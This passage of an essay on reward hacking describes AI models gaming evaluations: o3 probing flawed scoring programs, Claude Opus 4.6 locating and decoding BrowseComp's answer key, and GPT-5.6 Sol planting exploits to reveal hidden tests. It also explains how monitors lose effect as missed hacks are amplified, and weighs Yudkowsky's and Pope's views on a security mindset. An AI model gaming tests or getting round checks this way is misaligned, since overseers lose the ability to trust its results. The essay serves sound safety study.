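Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over, and used it to choose four orders for the problems. In real training, these orders delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary ones, although the loophole remained open.

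A model can learn to exploit tests before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model picks up the habit when hacks make up as little as 1 percent of the examples it learns from beforehand, and that the habit resurfaces in later reinforcement learning. These examples help the later search for exploits much as a good seed input helps a fuzzer.

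### Checks that give no hint of progress

AFL gets past a check quickly if it can make progress in small steps, and may never get past it otherwise. This suggests that, in general, an optimizer has nothing to build on when a safeguard responds to a near miss exactly as it does to a complete failure.

The rule holds when attempts are random. It also holds for the scoring calculation above, because if all 16 attempts fail with the same score, each is exactly average and they provide no training signal. If an exploit requires ten correct steps and is rewarded only after the last, partial progress is not reinforced.

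It fails once the attempts carry knowledge. The shortest way to exploit the missing `run_tests()` is probably an empty function:

```python
def run_tests(): pass
```

This line has 21 characters. Choosing each one at random from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard would produce it about once in 3 × 10⁴¹ attempts, and an attempt that got 20 right would earn no reward. A language model that can program was trained on many similar functions, and the instructions include the name, so it can write the whole line in one attempt without needing a reward for each character.

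BrowseComp, a test of how well models find information on the web, is a stricter example. Its answer key is encoded, and a partly decoded answer is useless. In March 2026, according to Rogero, Anthropic found runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which test it was taking and looked for the key online. It recovered the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others. A model that finds and understands the test's published source code can use it to help decode the answers instead of guessing.

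Error messages can also help an optimizer pass a test, even when the test gives no partial credit. In Zalewski's experiment, AFL ignored the JPEG decoder's error messages, but a person or a language model could have used them to look up the correct bytes. Withholding partial credit therefore achieves little if a model can run the test and read detailed error messages.

Some safeguards, such as digital signatures, resist even an informed search. Hidden tests offer similar protection only if the program under test cannot reach them. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

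### Whether training calls for a security mindset

Yudkowsky argues in a dialogue that people who build advanced AI should think like good security engineers. An ordinary careful programmer imagines attacks and blocks them one by one, while someone with a security mindset tries to remove the assumptions that safety depends on. For example, the ordinary programmer protects passwords by hiding the password file, and perhaps by encrypting it and hiding the key. The programmer with a security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, so that reading the file doesn't reveal the passwords.

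The same reasoning applies to o3's graphics program. METR's scoring software relied on the program under test not looking for the correct answer in the same running process. Calculating the answer on a separate machine, after the program has finished, would remove that reliance. Yudkowsky recommends that an advanced AI wait for approval before using new capabilities, rather than rely on an operator to notice them in time. He thinks developers should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty".

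The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argues that intuitions from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning. For example, swapping neighboring layers of a neural network does little damage, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. But this example shows only that neural networks cope well with arbitrary changes (Murphy, in Anderson and Needham's terms). It doesn't show how well they cope with changes that something has selected.

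Pope's main objection is that training contains no adversary. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none. He argues that a training technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, however, is close to a full solution, because the training algorithm does not change to defeat it.

In reward hacking, a safeguard can lose its effect in this way without an attacker. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts are hacks, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them and gives them no reward. The hacks it misses make up one attempt in 10,000. If training repeatedly doubles their odds, they make up nearly half of all attempts after 13 doublings. The monitor then catches almost no hacks, although neither it nor the training algorithm has changed.

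Pope's 99 percent, however, is the share of whole training runs that produce an AI with good values, and nothing within a run selects for the one failure in a hundred. Such selection would happen only if developers trained many models and kept those with the best scores. The monitor example therefore does not refute his argument, provided that the technique works 99 percent of the time. Developers would have to test the finished models to establish that rate, and a model may have learned to do well on such tests for the wrong reasons.

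Pope also argues that an AI does not have to be safe against every possible input. Users can get ChatGPT to break its rules with clever prompts, but it does not steer ordinary conversations toward such prompts. He writes that a system should be judged by whether it moves toward or away from situations that would corrupt its values. This standard is reasonable, but the hacking results suggest that current models fall short of it, at least on tests. When given a task and a flawed scoring program, o3 often looked for the flaw without any user prompting it to.

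Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He thinks developers should avoid creating one, and that this possibility does not make today's training an adversarial problem. Yudkowsky shares this aim but expects it to be much harder to achieve. The cases from 2026 are hard to place between these positions. OpenAI's training algorithm did not plan anything, but the models it was adjusting could read documentation, write exploits and try another route after OpenAI closed the first.
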